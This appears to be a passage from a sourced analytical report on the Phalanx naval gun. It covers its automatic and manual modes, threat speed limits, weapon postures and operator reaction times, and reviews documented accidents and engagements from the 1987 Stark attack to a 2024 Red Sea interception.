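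People argued about whether Phalanx should be left in automatic mode after Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf in 1987, killing 37 sailors. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, said he normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) also argued that automatic mode would have put the friendly aircraft common in the Gulf at greater risk.

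Unnamed industry sources disagreed, saying that a crew could program the system in any mode to look only for certain things, such as "something moving at the speed of a rocket" (*Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, Los Angeles Times).

Both sides were partly right. The newspaper gave the speed of an Exocet, the type of missile that hit the Stark, as 600 miles an hour, or about 270 metres a second. A minimum speed of 250 metres a second would still let the gun fire at an Exocet, and it would protect the friendly jet in the table, which flies at 180. But faster jets would still be at risk, such as the attack aircraft in Georgia Institute of Technology's study, which flies at 700 knots, or 360 metres a second, faster than the Exocet.

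Lowering the maximum to 300 metres a second would exclude that aircraft too, but it would also exclude every supersonic missile, and a jet flying at 270 would still be a target. No pair of limits can separate an aircraft from a missile that flies at the same speed. Brindel's worry was therefore reasonable, although suitable limits could have reduced the risk.

### Why Phalanx doesn't recognise friends

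Phalanx reportedly does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), so its computer lacks the information about identity that a reply to an IFF challenge would give. NavWeaps is the best public source for this claim, and no public official document seems to confirm it. Other accounts repeat it in nearly the same words, so they may share a source. The Navy's training manual, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, is at least consistent with the claim, since it describes the mount's radars, control panels and firing modes without mentioning IFF.

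The manual does list IFF as a separate part of the Ship Self-Defense System, a network that links the sensors and weapons on ships without Aegis. The network combines radar contacts, IFF replies and signals detected by other electronic sensors to identify and rank threats. It can then recommend an engagement to the crew or, in its own automatic mode, fire the weapons. An aircraft's IFF reply can therefore affect which contacts the network assigns to Phalanx.

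The first versions of Phalanx had no such link. The National Academies describe the original system as "completely autonomous" and say the Navy later integrated it with the Ship Self-Defense System and, on some ships, with Aegis. NavWeaps dates the first basic connection to Block 1A. Public descriptions don't make clear whether a friendly reply received by the network would stop a Phalanx that is in automatic mode and using its own radar. This matters for the returning jet because the mount can complete an engagement without help from the rest of the ship.

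### Sectors in which the gun may not fire

Phalanx also has limits on where it can point. NavWeaps reports that software and mechanical stops prevent the gun from firing into the ship's own structure. The site describes the mount's rotation as unlimited in one place, but its tables give a range of about 150 degrees to either side, which leaves a gap of 60 degrees. Block 1B can raise its barrels only to 85 degrees, so it cannot fire straight up.

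The mount does not fire at anything inside the gap, whether a friendly aircraft or an enemy missile. On a ship with several mounts, another gun may cover the gap, which protects the ship but exposes the aircraft to fire.

The stops protect only the ship that carries the gun. NavWeaps mentions no automatic sector around other friendly ships, and none of the three tests covers what is behind the target. Rounds that miss can travel several kilometres. In 1991, four rounds from a frigate's Phalanx hit the battleship USS Missouri, about 5 kilometres away.

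### Safe approach routes

A commander can also keep friendly aircraft away from the gun. A US Navy manual from the Second World War, hosted by ibiblio, warned that radar alone could not identify every aircraft because of weaknesses in identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, and that gunners had to recognise nearby aircraft by eye. The manual made the ship's control centre responsible for warning friendly aircraft to leave gun range, and described approach sectors to help the gun crews.

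No approach-route rule specific to Phalanx appears to be public, but crews presumably have one, since carriers have launched and landed aircraft within range of these guns for decades. In the illustrative rule, a route could protect a returning jet by keeping it out of range or by making it slow down below the minimum speed before it gets close. Both depend on the pilot following the route and the crew knowing what limits are set. A damaged jet that is short of fuel may have to fly straight in instead of following the route.

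Block 1B's camera gives crews a modern way to recognise targets by eye. An operator has over a minute to look at the picture while a helicopter flying at 40 metres a second covers 3,000 metres. A jet at 180 metres a second covers the same distance in 17 seconds, and a missile at 300 metres a second covers it in 10.

Ships with longer-range weapons and more ways to identify aircraft can still fire on friendly aircraft by mistake. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the American cruiser shot down one friendly jet and nearly hit another. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it, and the jet landed safely on its carrier.

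## What do the human operators control, and how quickly must they act?

The crew of a ship with Phalanx can decide before an attack whether the gun can fire at all, whether it must wait for a person's command, and which speeds make a contact a target. Once a missile is approaching, an operator has only seconds to approve or stop a shot.

### The panels and the people at them

Sailors can run Phalanx from two places. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a page of Navy training material, lists a local control panel, the Mark 339, and a remote one, the Mark 340. The local panel is near the mount. The remote panel is in the combat information centre, the room inside the ship where sailors track what is around it and direct its weapons.

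*Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) reports that between 10 and 20 sailors are on watch in a combat information center at a time, under a tactical action officer. A retired cruiser captain told Ziezulewicz that each sailor typically listens to a different voice circuit in each ear. An operator who wants to know whether a contact is friendly may therefore have to ask a colleague who is already following two conversations.

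Early Phalanx mounts had a crew of three. Later versions may need only one person at a monitoring station, plus at least two more to change the ammunition, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. That one person may also have another job. On USS Stark in 1987, one technician was responsible for both Phalanx and a fire-control radar, according to the investigation report released by the U.S. Navy (2018).

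### What each setting leaves to the operator

| Setting | What Phalanx does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Has power but does not engage | Has to change the setting before the gun can fire |
| Manual mode | Finds and evaluates a threat, then shows "recommend fire" | Fires the gun or declines to |
| Automatic mode | Carries out the whole engagement | Watches, and can order hold fire |
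| Surface mode | Tracks a boat or slow aircraft | Identifies it by camera and fires |

The name "manual" is slightly misleading, because the computer still finds the contact and applies the threat criteria, and the operator doesn't search for the target or aim the gun. An operator in manual mode can reject a bad recommendation, but presumably gets no prompt about a missile that the computer has missed. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that Phalanx in manual mode "would not have fired, but it should have provided alarms".

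Hold fire seems to correspond to what the Navy's training manual, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, calls a manual override, which lets the operator disengage a target. The Navy has published little about how the control works, such as whether it takes one action or several, or how soon the gun stops. The calculations below assume that the gun stops at once, which overstates the operator's control.

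Surface mode, the Block 1B setting for boats and slow aircraft, gives the operator more time. A boat moving at 20 metres a second, or about 40 knots, takes three minutes to cover 3,600 metres, long enough for the operator to look at the camera picture and ask the bridge about the boat.

### Who may order automatic mode

The captain decides, within limits that more senior commanders set. The most detailed public account is a set of slides from a US Navy course, apparently for future captains, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts. The slides are based on a Navy tactical note whose number suggests it dates from 1994, so today's rules may differ.

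The note divides readiness into three "weapon postures". According to FAS's *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose*, the Navy wanted them to prevent accidental firings, and the "Saratoga incident" prompted it to act. In 1992, the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga mistakenly fired two Sea Sparrow missiles at a Turkish destroyer, killing five of the destroyer's crew.

Posture 3 is the most restrictive. The crew removes the weapons' firing devices, which the captain keeps, and the ammunition stays locked up. FAS's *Weapon Posture 3* recommends this posture for a ship in its home port or nearby waters, and warns that leaving the posture may take several hours. In the slide's notes, the instructor asks students to turn to the tactical note's page on close-in weapons, so the postures evidently applied to Phalanx.

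In posture 2, the firing devices are still removed, but they are held by people the captain has authorised. FAS's *Weapon Posture 2* recommends it for routine steaming on deployment and allows several minutes for the change to a higher state. In three minutes, a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 54 kilometres. A ship in posture 2 therefore needs warning before a sea-skimming missile comes over the horizon to get its gun ready in time.

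With the devices installed, the ship is in posture 1. Its systems may then track and engage automatically "at command discretion", according to FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*. However, according to the instructor's notes, no weapon, including Phalanx, can fire from any of the three postures until an operator moves it to "a more tactical mode". The course recommended that captains add their own setting for times of greater danger, called "Tactical", according to FAS's *Ship Systems Configuration*, and automatic fire presumably belonged in that setting.

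Senior commanders choose a posture for a whole group of ships, and they can choose a different one for each kind of weapon. For the Fifth Fleet, which operates in the Middle East, FAS's *Battle Group Operations* gives posture 1 for air defence but posture 2 for anti-submarine weapons. A captain who sees a threat can raise the ship's readiness without waiting for permission. FAS's *Weapon Postures & ROE* says the captain has a duty to do so and to keep the immediate superior informed. According to FAS's *Transition Between Weapon Postures*, no superior had ever overruled a captain who raised readiness in the face of a threat.

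The captain may be asleep when a threat appears, so another officer also needs the authority to respond. FAS's *Division Officer Training* explains that the tactical action officer represents the captain in the use of weapons and the defence of the ship. The captain's written battle orders determine how much freedom that officer has. FAS's *Battle Orders* advises captains to specify the mode for each piece of equipment, the officer's authority to release weapons, and "pre-planned responses" for a sudden change from peace to combat. FAS's *Fighting Notebook* describes a companion notebook that contains a summary of the rules of engagement, a timeline for each threat and a checklist for reconfiguring the ship's systems.

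Much of the thinking behind an order to go to automatic mode may therefore have been done days earlier. The officer on watch still has to recognise that the situation matches the one in the orders, but doesn't have to work out a response from scratch.

The course acknowledged that the postures may impede a ship's ability to defend itself. The instructor also counted more than 15 major weapons accidents or incidents after the Navy introduced them. But locking the firing devices in the captain's safe is an unusually solid safeguard, because neither a software error nor a tired operator can then fire the gun.

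### British and Dutch practice

In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that Phalanx Block 1B mounts rotate between Royal Navy warships and the support ships of the Royal Fleet Auxiliary. The Ministry of Defence had called Phalanx "automated" in a doctrine document that it later withdrew. That document defined an "autonomous" machine as one that could understand "higher-level intent", which no close-in gun comes close to doing.

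The label doesn't show much about what British operators do. Watts, who co-wrote the air defence catalogue with Bode, said that researchers generally can't use public material to verify an operator's role in authorising a strike. He asked the government to release more information about that role. British captains may follow much the same routine as American ones, but there is no public British equivalent of the American slides.

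The Dutch Goalkeeper reportedly uses identification friend or foe (IFF), whereas a Phalanx operator must learn from elsewhere in the ship whether an aircraft is friendly.

Goalkeeper is no slower, though. According to a commonly repeated figure, it takes 5.5 seconds from detecting a sea-skimming missile at twice the speed of sound to destroying it, with the engagement starting at 1,500 metres and ending at 300. At about 680 metres a second, the missile covers those 1,200 metres in 1.8 seconds. An operator who took 2 seconds to react to the start of firing would be too late to affect the engagement.

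### How many seconds?

NavWeaps reports that Phalanx ranks threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600. The distance between the two is 5,500 metres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in about 18 seconds:

5,500 ÷ 300 ≈ 18 seconds

A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers it in about 6.

"Engage" probably includes more than firing, given the earlier figures for the gun's range. To hit a missile at 1,500 metres, the gun has to fire when the missile is about 1,900 metres away if it is travelling at 300 metres a second, or about 2,700 metres away if it is travelling at 900 metres a second. The table therefore adds the time between the missile reaching 3,600 metres and that first useful shot.

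| Missile's speed | From 9,100 m to 3,600 m | From 3,600 m to first useful shot | From 3,600 m to the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 18 s | 5.6 s | 12 s |
| 600 m/s | 9 s | 2.1 s | 6 s |
| 900 m/s | 6 s | 1.0 s | 4 s |

How much of this time an operator in manual mode gets depends on when "recommend fire" appears, which the Navy hasn't made public. If it appears as soon as the computer ranks the threat, the operator has about 24 seconds to approve firing at the slowest missile and 7 seconds for the fastest. If it appears at 3,600 metres, the operator has 5.6 seconds for the slowest and 1 second for the fastest.

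As a rough check, the Navy's training manual puts the time between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it at less than a minute. The 18 seconds between ranking and engagement for the slowest missile fit within that and leave some time for the radar to detect and track it first.

### How quickly can a person act?

In laboratory tests, people typically press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, and take longer if they have to choose between several buttons. Drivers braking for something unexpected often need about a second and a half. These are all times for reacting to a fairly clear signal, and don't include working out whether a radar contact is an enemy.

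There seem to be no published response times for Phalanx operators, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose a practised operator who already expects an attack needs 2 seconds to see the recommendation and fire, and one who first checks with a colleague needs 10 seconds.

If the recommendation to fire doesn't come until the missile is 3,600 metres away, an operator who takes 2 seconds to respond still fires in time against a missile travelling at 300 metres a second, but fires a second late against one travelling at 900. The faster missile is then 1,800 metres away, and the first rounds meet it at about 1,000 metres instead of 1,500, which cuts the gun's useful range by a third. The gun may still stop the missile, but it has only about a second left before the missile reaches the ship.

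An operator who needs 10 seconds to check a target can check a subsonic missile only if the recommendation comes early. Against the fastest missile, even an early recommendation leaves only 7 seconds, which is not enough time for the check.

Manual mode is therefore workable against a single subsonic missile, provided that the operator is alert and has decided in advance to trust the computer's recommendation. In that case the operator still gives the command to fire, but the computer mostly decides whether the contact is hostile.

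### What happens after a late "hold fire"

In automatic mode the operator's problem is the reverse, since the gun will fire unless someone stops it. At 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, the gun fires 150 rounds before an operator who needs 2 seconds can stop it:

75 × 2 = 150 rounds

That is about a tenth of a full magazine. At the lower rate of 3,000 rounds a minute, it would be 100 rounds.

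The operator's hold-fire command may not have stopped any firing. A 100-round burst at the higher rate lasts 1.3 seconds, so an operator who took 2 seconds to react would have been too late to interrupt it and could only have prevented the next burst.

No one can recall rounds once they are fired, and they take about 1.4 seconds to reach a target at 1,500 metres. If the operator stops a continuous burst after 2 seconds, roughly 50 rounds have already reached the target's distance and 100 are still in flight. Even if the operator reacts in a quarter of a second, as fast as people react in laboratory tests, the gun fires 19 rounds in that time.

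If the target is a friendly aircraft, the operator has to use hold fire before the first shot. The display or the movement of the mount might give some warning. But the panel shows a contact as a threat if the computer has classed it as one, so to stop the gun in time, the operator must already have information that the computer lacks.

### Control before an engagement and during it

The table puts the crew's decisions in the order in which they come. The times for the last three use the missile speeds above.

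| Decision | Who makes it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Install the firing devices | Captain | Minutes to hours |
| Choose automatic or manual mode | Captain, or tactical action officer under the captain's orders | Anything from seconds to hours |
| Set the speed limits for targets | Operator, presumably under the same orders | As long as no threat is close |
| Approve a shot in manual mode | Operator | About 1 to 24 seconds |
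| Order hold fire before the first shot | Operator | About 1 to 24 seconds |
| Order hold fire during a burst | Operator | About a second |

The crew's early decisions have the most effect, and the crew has the most time to make them. A captain who leaves the gun in manual mode prevents it from firing without approval, and one who raises the minimum target speed protects all aircraft flying below that speed. A hold-fire order affects only one engagement, and only if the operator gives it in time.

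If a friendly jet is returning at 180 metres a second and the ship's air controllers tell the Phalanx operator about it when it is 20 kilometres away, the operator has nearly two minutes to order hold fire or switch to manual mode. An operator who learns about the jet when the gun starts to turn may have only a few seconds. These actions are therefore a dependable safeguard only when the crew knows about the jet well in advance.

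One objection to relying on early decisions is that they go out of date. A captain may order automatic mode because there are no friendly aircraft nearby. Ten minutes later, a jet flying at 180 metres a second could have arrived from 108 kilometres away. The order was reasonable when the captain gave it, but it would still be in force after the reason for it had gone.

The crew has to keep reviewing the decision to use automatic mode for as long as the gun stays in it. A supervisor who follows the air traffic and knows what is due to arrive in the next few minutes can do more than one who watches the gun's panel and waits for a mistake. Keeping the period in automatic mode short also helps, because less can change during it. Long watches with nothing to correct cause other problems.

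The operator can still use hold fire to stop the gun when it keeps shooting at a false contact, or at wreckage that no longer threatens anyone. But if the operator mistakenly holds fire for five seconds against a real missile, it comes 1,500 metres closer at a speed of 300 metres a second. At 900 metres a second it would cover 4,500 metres, which is more than the distance from the engagement point to the ship.

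### When there is time for a real decision

Operators have more time when the contact is slow. An attack drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 110 seconds to get from 9,100 metres to 3,600. In that time, an operator can study the camera picture, ask the carrier whether it has anything in the air, and still have time to fire.

The officers Ziezulewicz interviewed call the routine "hook and look". A watchstander selects a contact on the radar, gathers information about it from the ship's other sensors and from other ships, and checks again if the sources disagree. A former destroyer captain gave the example of an unknown contact at 10,000 feet, flying at 340 knots towards the carrier. He would first assume it was a friendly F/A-18, and other systems would soon confirm this. At that speed, the contact would take about 31 seconds to cover the same 5,500 metres.

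Slow contacts are also harder to judge. An active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile out of Yemen was recognizable by its origin and speed, but the drones "just act like airplanes", which can be friendly or hostile. So the fastest targets, which leave the least time for a decision, also need the least. This is a fair argument for using automatic mode against fast missiles and requiring a person's approval for everything slower, which is roughly how the Navy set up Block 1B.

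The extra time shrinks when many contacts arrive together. If 15 drones and aircraft approach at once and one person must check them all in 110 seconds, each gets about 7 seconds, no more than the supersonic missile allows. A full watch team can share the work, but its members must agree on which contact is which. The former destroyer captain said people or radar systems can "swap tracks", confusing a drone with a friendly jet at the same bearing and distance.

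Early warning helps with fast missiles as well. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reports that American destroyers had usually intercepted Houthi missiles at eight miles or more. The missile that USS Gravely shot down with Phalanx in January 2024 came within a mile. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers eight miles in about 43 seconds and one mile in about 5. A crew that tracks the launching aircraft may have even longer. The Stark's crew had almost five minutes between the Iraqi fighter's turn towards the ship and the first hit, which was enough time to put someone at the Phalanx panel and choose a mode.

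Radar can also give false warnings. In the Red Sea, displays sometimes showed what looked like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots, about 400 metres a second, which then disappeared. Crews learned to dismiss these as clutter. The former destroyer captain worried that they might do this so routinely that "you could end up dropping a missile", meaning that they would dismiss a real one. At 780 knots, an operator would have about 14 seconds between the ranking and engagement distances to notice that an object hadn't disappeared.

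## What does the record of Phalanx in use show?

Phalanx entered service in 1980, and the public record of its accidents and combat uses at sea is still short. Seven cases are fairly well known, and 39 people died in them. Thirty-seven of them were aboard USS Stark, where the gun never fired. The other two died in exercises in which the gun fired.

The evidence is uneven. The Navy released its investigation of the Stark attack with long passages blacked out, and the Pentagon published two versions of its account of a 1991 accident. The widely available accounts of the 1983, 1989 and 1994 accidents are only a few sentences long. Official findings give the gun's mode in only two of the seven cases, and in one of those the ship's captain gave a different account.

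### USS Stark, 1987: the gun stayed in standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently because the pilot mistook it for an Iranian ship. An American radar aircraft had been tracking the Mirage for about an hour, and USS Coontz kept relaying the fighter's position. The times below come from the U.S. Navy investigation and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

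| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The Phalanx operator goes to the toilet without telling the tactical action officer |
| 20:58 | The ship's radar picks up the fighter about 70 miles away |
| 21:03 | A radar operator asks to warn the pilot by radio, and the tactical action officer tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | The fighter turns towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody notices |
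| 21:07 | The pilot fires the first missile at 22.5 nautical miles; the tactical action officer notices the turn |
| 21:08 | The crew sends two radio warnings; the pilot fires the second missile |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit |

The first missile flew at about 270 metres a second and took roughly two and a half minutes to reach the ship, so the tactical action officer had about that long to get the gun working. He sent an ensign to the weapons console. The ensign had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get up from the seat there, and nobody ordered any weapon to engage.

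Accounts of the gun's setting conflict. Brindel, the captain, said he was keeping it in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Navy's investigators found that it was in standby throughout the attack and that nobody switched it even to manual. According to the Naval Institute, it was off until about 21:08, when the crew put it in standby. The investigators had testimony from the watch team, so their finding is stronger than Brindel's statement. Their finding may also explain why nobody reported an alarm, which had puzzled officials who thought the gun was in manual.

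The Naval Institute judged that Phalanx might have countered both missiles if it had been in automatic mode and the ship had turned side-on. The turn mattered because the Stark's only Phalanx stood near the stern and faced aft, so the 60-degree gap in its rotation covered 30 degrees on each side of the bow. The ship was heading 300 degrees and the missiles came from 270, which put them 30 degrees to the left of her bow, almost exactly along the edge of the gap. A 30-degree turn to the right would have brought them well inside the gun's arc. The Stark held her course from the first radar contact until the second missile hit.

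The gun also had a known fault that made it intermittently fail one of its operability tests. The cause turned out to be a badly connected wire in its elevation circuitry. The crew should have test-fired the gun every month to check its calibration, but had last done so eight weeks earlier. Some wrongly believed they could fire it only in an approved gunnery area.

Soon after the attack, an official told the Los Angeles Times that the ship's daily readiness report mentioned no problem with Phalanx. The investigation found that Brindel knew about the fault and chose not to report it, because an officer had told him that the gun would work in a setting called "Battle Short" and the suspect part was already on order.

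The fault makes it less certain that the gun would have stopped the missiles, but it doesn't explain why nobody switched the gun on. The Navy's report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". The Navy reprimanded Brindel and the tactical action officer, and both left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

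The Stark's captain, Brindel, believed the crew was in readiness condition III Yellow, but his watch team believed it was III White, so the weapons console wasn't set up for use. Three days earlier, the Coontz had responded to a similar approach by turning broadside, loading a missile and arming its chaff launchers while it waited for the pilot to answer. That pilot never turned towards the Coontz, so nobody knows whether these preparations would have been enough, but they show that a crew in the same waters could do much more than the Stark's did.

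Brindel kept the Stark's Phalanx out of automatic mode to protect friendly aircraft, so someone had to be at the panel to change the setting if a missile came. The operator had left 19 minutes before the first hit.

### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991: fire at a cloud of chaff

The best-documented case of a Phalanx firing at the wrong object in automatic mode comes from the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi-held Faylaka Island, with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles off its port side. The Missouri launched chaff, and the Jarrett's Phalanx fired a short burst at it.

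The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. The rounds had lost most of their energy by then. All but one bounced off and left dents, and the other went through thin metal and a guest berth. Nobody was hurt.

According to both versions of the Pentagon's account, the gun was in automatic engagement mode. It "experienced an anomaly" in the earlier version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H*, and "malfunctioned" in the later one, but neither explains what went wrong. Some other accounts call the setting "automatic target-acquisition mode", which could mean that the gun only found targets by itself and left the firing to a person. The Pentagon's description is more convincing, because none of these accounts mentions anyone giving a command to fire.

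The accounts differ more on when the burst happened. The Pentagon places it during an attack by an Iraqi Silkworm missile, which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it during a later false alarm, after the Gloucester had left. In this version, the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. The Missouri's chaff fell between her and the Jarrett, whose crew had already set Phalanx to engage automatically.

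The Pentagon's account would mean that the Jarrett's crew had the gun in automatic mode while a real missile was in the air, while The War Zone's would mean that a human mistake about some smoke led to the chaff and then to the burst. The later date also fits the article's statement that the Jarrett was too far away to fire at the Silkworm. But the Pentagon drew on the recollections of an officer who had served aboard the Missouri, and the public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

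It is also unclear whether the gun worked as designed. A chaff cloud drifts with the wind, at perhaps 10 metres a second. Even if the ship was steaming towards it at 15 metres a second, the cloud should have been much too slow to pass a speed test meant for missiles. So either the Jarrett's crew had set a very low minimum speed, or the radar measured the cloud's speed as higher than it was.

The Missouri's experience provides some evidence for a radar fault on the Jarrett. During the Silkworm attack, the Missouri's crew launched chaff and switched her four Phalanx mounts from standby to automatic, but none of them fired, according to The War Zone. Chaff evidently doesn't always set the gun off. One possible cause of a fault is interference between radars, which happened in the same gulf in 1995, but no public investigation confirms this for the Jarrett.

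The Missouri's four Phalanx mounts didn't fire at the Silkworm either. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, flares and chaff confused the missile, which crossed close behind the ship before HMS Gloucester shot it down. The missile may have stayed out of Phalanx's range, or it may have stopped qualifying as a threat once it was moving away.

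Whatever the Jarrett's radar measured, her crew had left the gun free to fire towards a friendly battleship, and the Missouri's crew had put a large radar reflector in the air nearby. Both were sensible defences against a missile, but using them together safely required the crews to coordinate, for example by agreeing that the Jarrett would not fire in the Missouri's direction.

### Yūgiri, 1996: an order given too early

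On 4 June 1996, during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was supposed to fire her Phalanx at a target towed by an American A-6 attack aircraft, but the gun shot down the aircraft instead. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that the pilot told his wife the rounds hit the centre of the plane and missed the cockpit. The pilot and his bombardier ejected, and the Yūgiri picked them up.

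The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) quoted a Japanese navy official who at first thought a mechanical problem might be to blame. The two navies stopped the ships' live firing until they had investigated. In October, Japanese investigators blamed the gunnery officer and the captain. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position.

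Other accounts describe the mistake a little differently, as an order to fire before the plane had left the area the gun could reach. The two descriptions are compatible, since confirming the plane's position was presumably meant to ensure that it was clear of that area. The gun's mode doesn't appear to be public, so the officer may have told an operator to fire manually or released the gun to engage by itself.

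The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on unofficial sources, gives enough figures to estimate how early the order came. The plane was flying at 340 knots, or 175 metres a second, with the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. The target would therefore have reached any point on the route 31 to 34 seconds after the plane:

5,500 ÷ 175 ≈ 31 seconds

6,000 ÷ 175 ≈ 34 seconds

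If the plane flew straight past the ship, the target was still far out of range when the plane went by. The gun did not need to fire until the target was about 1,750 metres away, more than 20 seconds later. An officer could have waited until the plane had passed and still fired at the target in time. By then the plane would have been moving away, so the computer would have discarded it.

Before that, the computer had little basis for telling the two apart, because the plane and target were on the same course at the same speed, with the plane in front. The radar may have locked on to the plane directly, or locked on to the target and then followed the tow cable to the plane. The first explanation is simpler, because the target was still several kilometres behind the plane when the plane was within range. In either case, only a person's knowledge of which contact was which protected the crew,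 and the gunnery officer gave the order before using that knowledge.

The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* points out that the cameras fitted since then help to avoid such accidents. A camera could probably have shown the difference between a twin-engined aircraft and a target 2 metres long and 18 centimetres wide, but it would have helped only if someone had looked at the picture before giving the order.

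### USS Antrim, 1983, and USS El Paso, 1989: what happens after a hit

The first known death from the use of Phalanx happened after the gun hit its intended target. On 10 February 1983, the frigate USS Antrim fired her Phalanx at a drone in an exercise off the US East Coast and destroyed it at close range. Debris bounced off the sea and struck the ship, where the drone's remaining fuel started a fire. A civilian instructor on board died. Brief accounts of the accident don't give the gun's mode, but the mode matters little because the crew wanted the drone shot down.

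The bounce probably allowed the debris to travel much farther. A piece that starts 10 metres above the water, moving forward at 250 metres a second, falls into the sea after about 1.4 seconds and 350 metres. Without a bounce, wreckage from farther out would not reach the ship. The drone's real height and speed aren't public, and air resistance would shorten the distance. An operator's hold-fire order can't prevent this kind of accident. To reduce the risk, a crew has to keep the drone on a course that passes the ship at a distance, or hit it earlier.

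On 13 October 1989, the crew of USS El Paso, an amphibious cargo ship, was shooting at a drone in a similar exercise. The gun hit the drone and then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

A falling drone that is approaching at high speed can still meet the threat criteria, as can loose wreckage. The check that should have ended the engagement evidently did not register that the drone had been destroyed. The gun was probably in automatic mode. The public accounts don't specify the mode, but in manual someone would have had to give the second command to fire, and no account mentions one.

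An operator would have had little time to stop the gun. A drone that starts to fall from 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds to reach the water, and a gun firing at 3,000 rounds a minute for that whole time would use about 225 rounds. An operator who needed 2 seconds to react could have kept more than half of those rounds from being fired, but would have had to realise both that the drone was disabled and that the Iwo Jima was behind it. It would have been safer to plan for this before the exercise, by keeping other ships out of the line of fire or by agreeing to order hold fire at the first hit.

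### USS Lake Erie, 1994: rounds left in the gun

On 5 May 1994, sailors on the cruiser USS Lake Erie, berthed in Pearl Harbor, were testing the firing circuit of its port-side Phalanx during routine maintenance when the gun fired two depleted-uranium rounds. The Navy believes they landed in undeveloped mountains near the town of Aiea, and nobody reported any injury or damage.

Navy lawyers who investigated found that the crew had missed two rounds in the ammunition feed because it had not properly carried out the required inspections before and after earlier firing. There was no target, and the threat criteria played no part. A test of the firing circuit is safe only if the gun is empty. The Navy's weapon postures keep ammunition locked up in a home port, but they don't help if rounds are left in the gun without anyone knowing.

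### USS Gravely, 2024: a missile shot down

At about 11:30 p.m. on 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. There were no injuries or damage. TWZ notes, citing CNN, that this was the first time since the Houthi attacks began that an American warship had needed to use Phalanx against an incoming threat.

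The Phalanx on the Gravely stopped a missile that had got through the ship's other defenses, which is what the Navy bought it to do. How the missile got so close was unclear at the time. The public accounts leave out the gun's mode and what the crew had ordered, so they don't show whether it fired by itself or an operator approved the shot. The incident is therefore good evidence that the weapon can work in combat, but not evidence about automatic mode in particular.

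The press reported the gun's part in the engagement, but the US Central Command statement quoted in EurAsian Times' *US Navy’s 4,000 Rounds-A-Minute Phalanx Gun Shoots Down Houthi Missile* names only the ship, not the weapon. There appears to be no confirmed public report of another kill by a shipboard Phalanx in 2025 or 2026, including from the war with Iran. But if the Navy doesn't routinely name the weapon, other kills may have gone unreported.

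### Sorting the causes

Some accidents had more than one cause, so the El Paso and the Jarrett each appear twice.

| Cause | Case | Gun's setting | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object met the criteria | Jarrett | Automatic | Speed test, or the radar measurement behind it |
| Wrong object met the criteria | El Paso | Probably automatic | Check that the target was destroyed |
| Human order at the wrong moment | Yūgiri | Not public | Confirming the plane's position |
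| Weapon not activated | Stark | Standby; captain said manual | Operator at the panel, and a clear readiness order |
| Fire beyond the target | El Paso, hitting Iwo Jima | Probably automatic | Keeping ships out of the line of fire |
| Fire beyond the target | Jarrett, hitting Missouri | Automatic | Coordination between the two crews |
| Maintenance | Lake Erie | Circuit test in port | Inspection for leftover rounds |
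| Debris from a correct hit | Antrim | Not public | Distance between drone and ship |

The Jarrett accident is the only documented case of an automatic engagement of the wrong object, and the El Paso accident is probably another. In each of the other accidents, the machine's choice of target was correct, was irrelevant, or resulted from a human order. People had to take most of the useful precautions before the gun fired.

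This record contains no known case of an operator preventing an accident with a hold-fire order. Such cases may have happened without being recorded, because an order that works leaves no damage for investigators to examine or newspapers to report.

### Why the record can't yield an error rate

It is tempting to look at one or two wrong automatic engagements in more than 40 years and conclude that automatic mode is very safe. But the number of accidents is only half of what the calculation needs:

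error rate = wrong engagements ÷ hours in automatic mode

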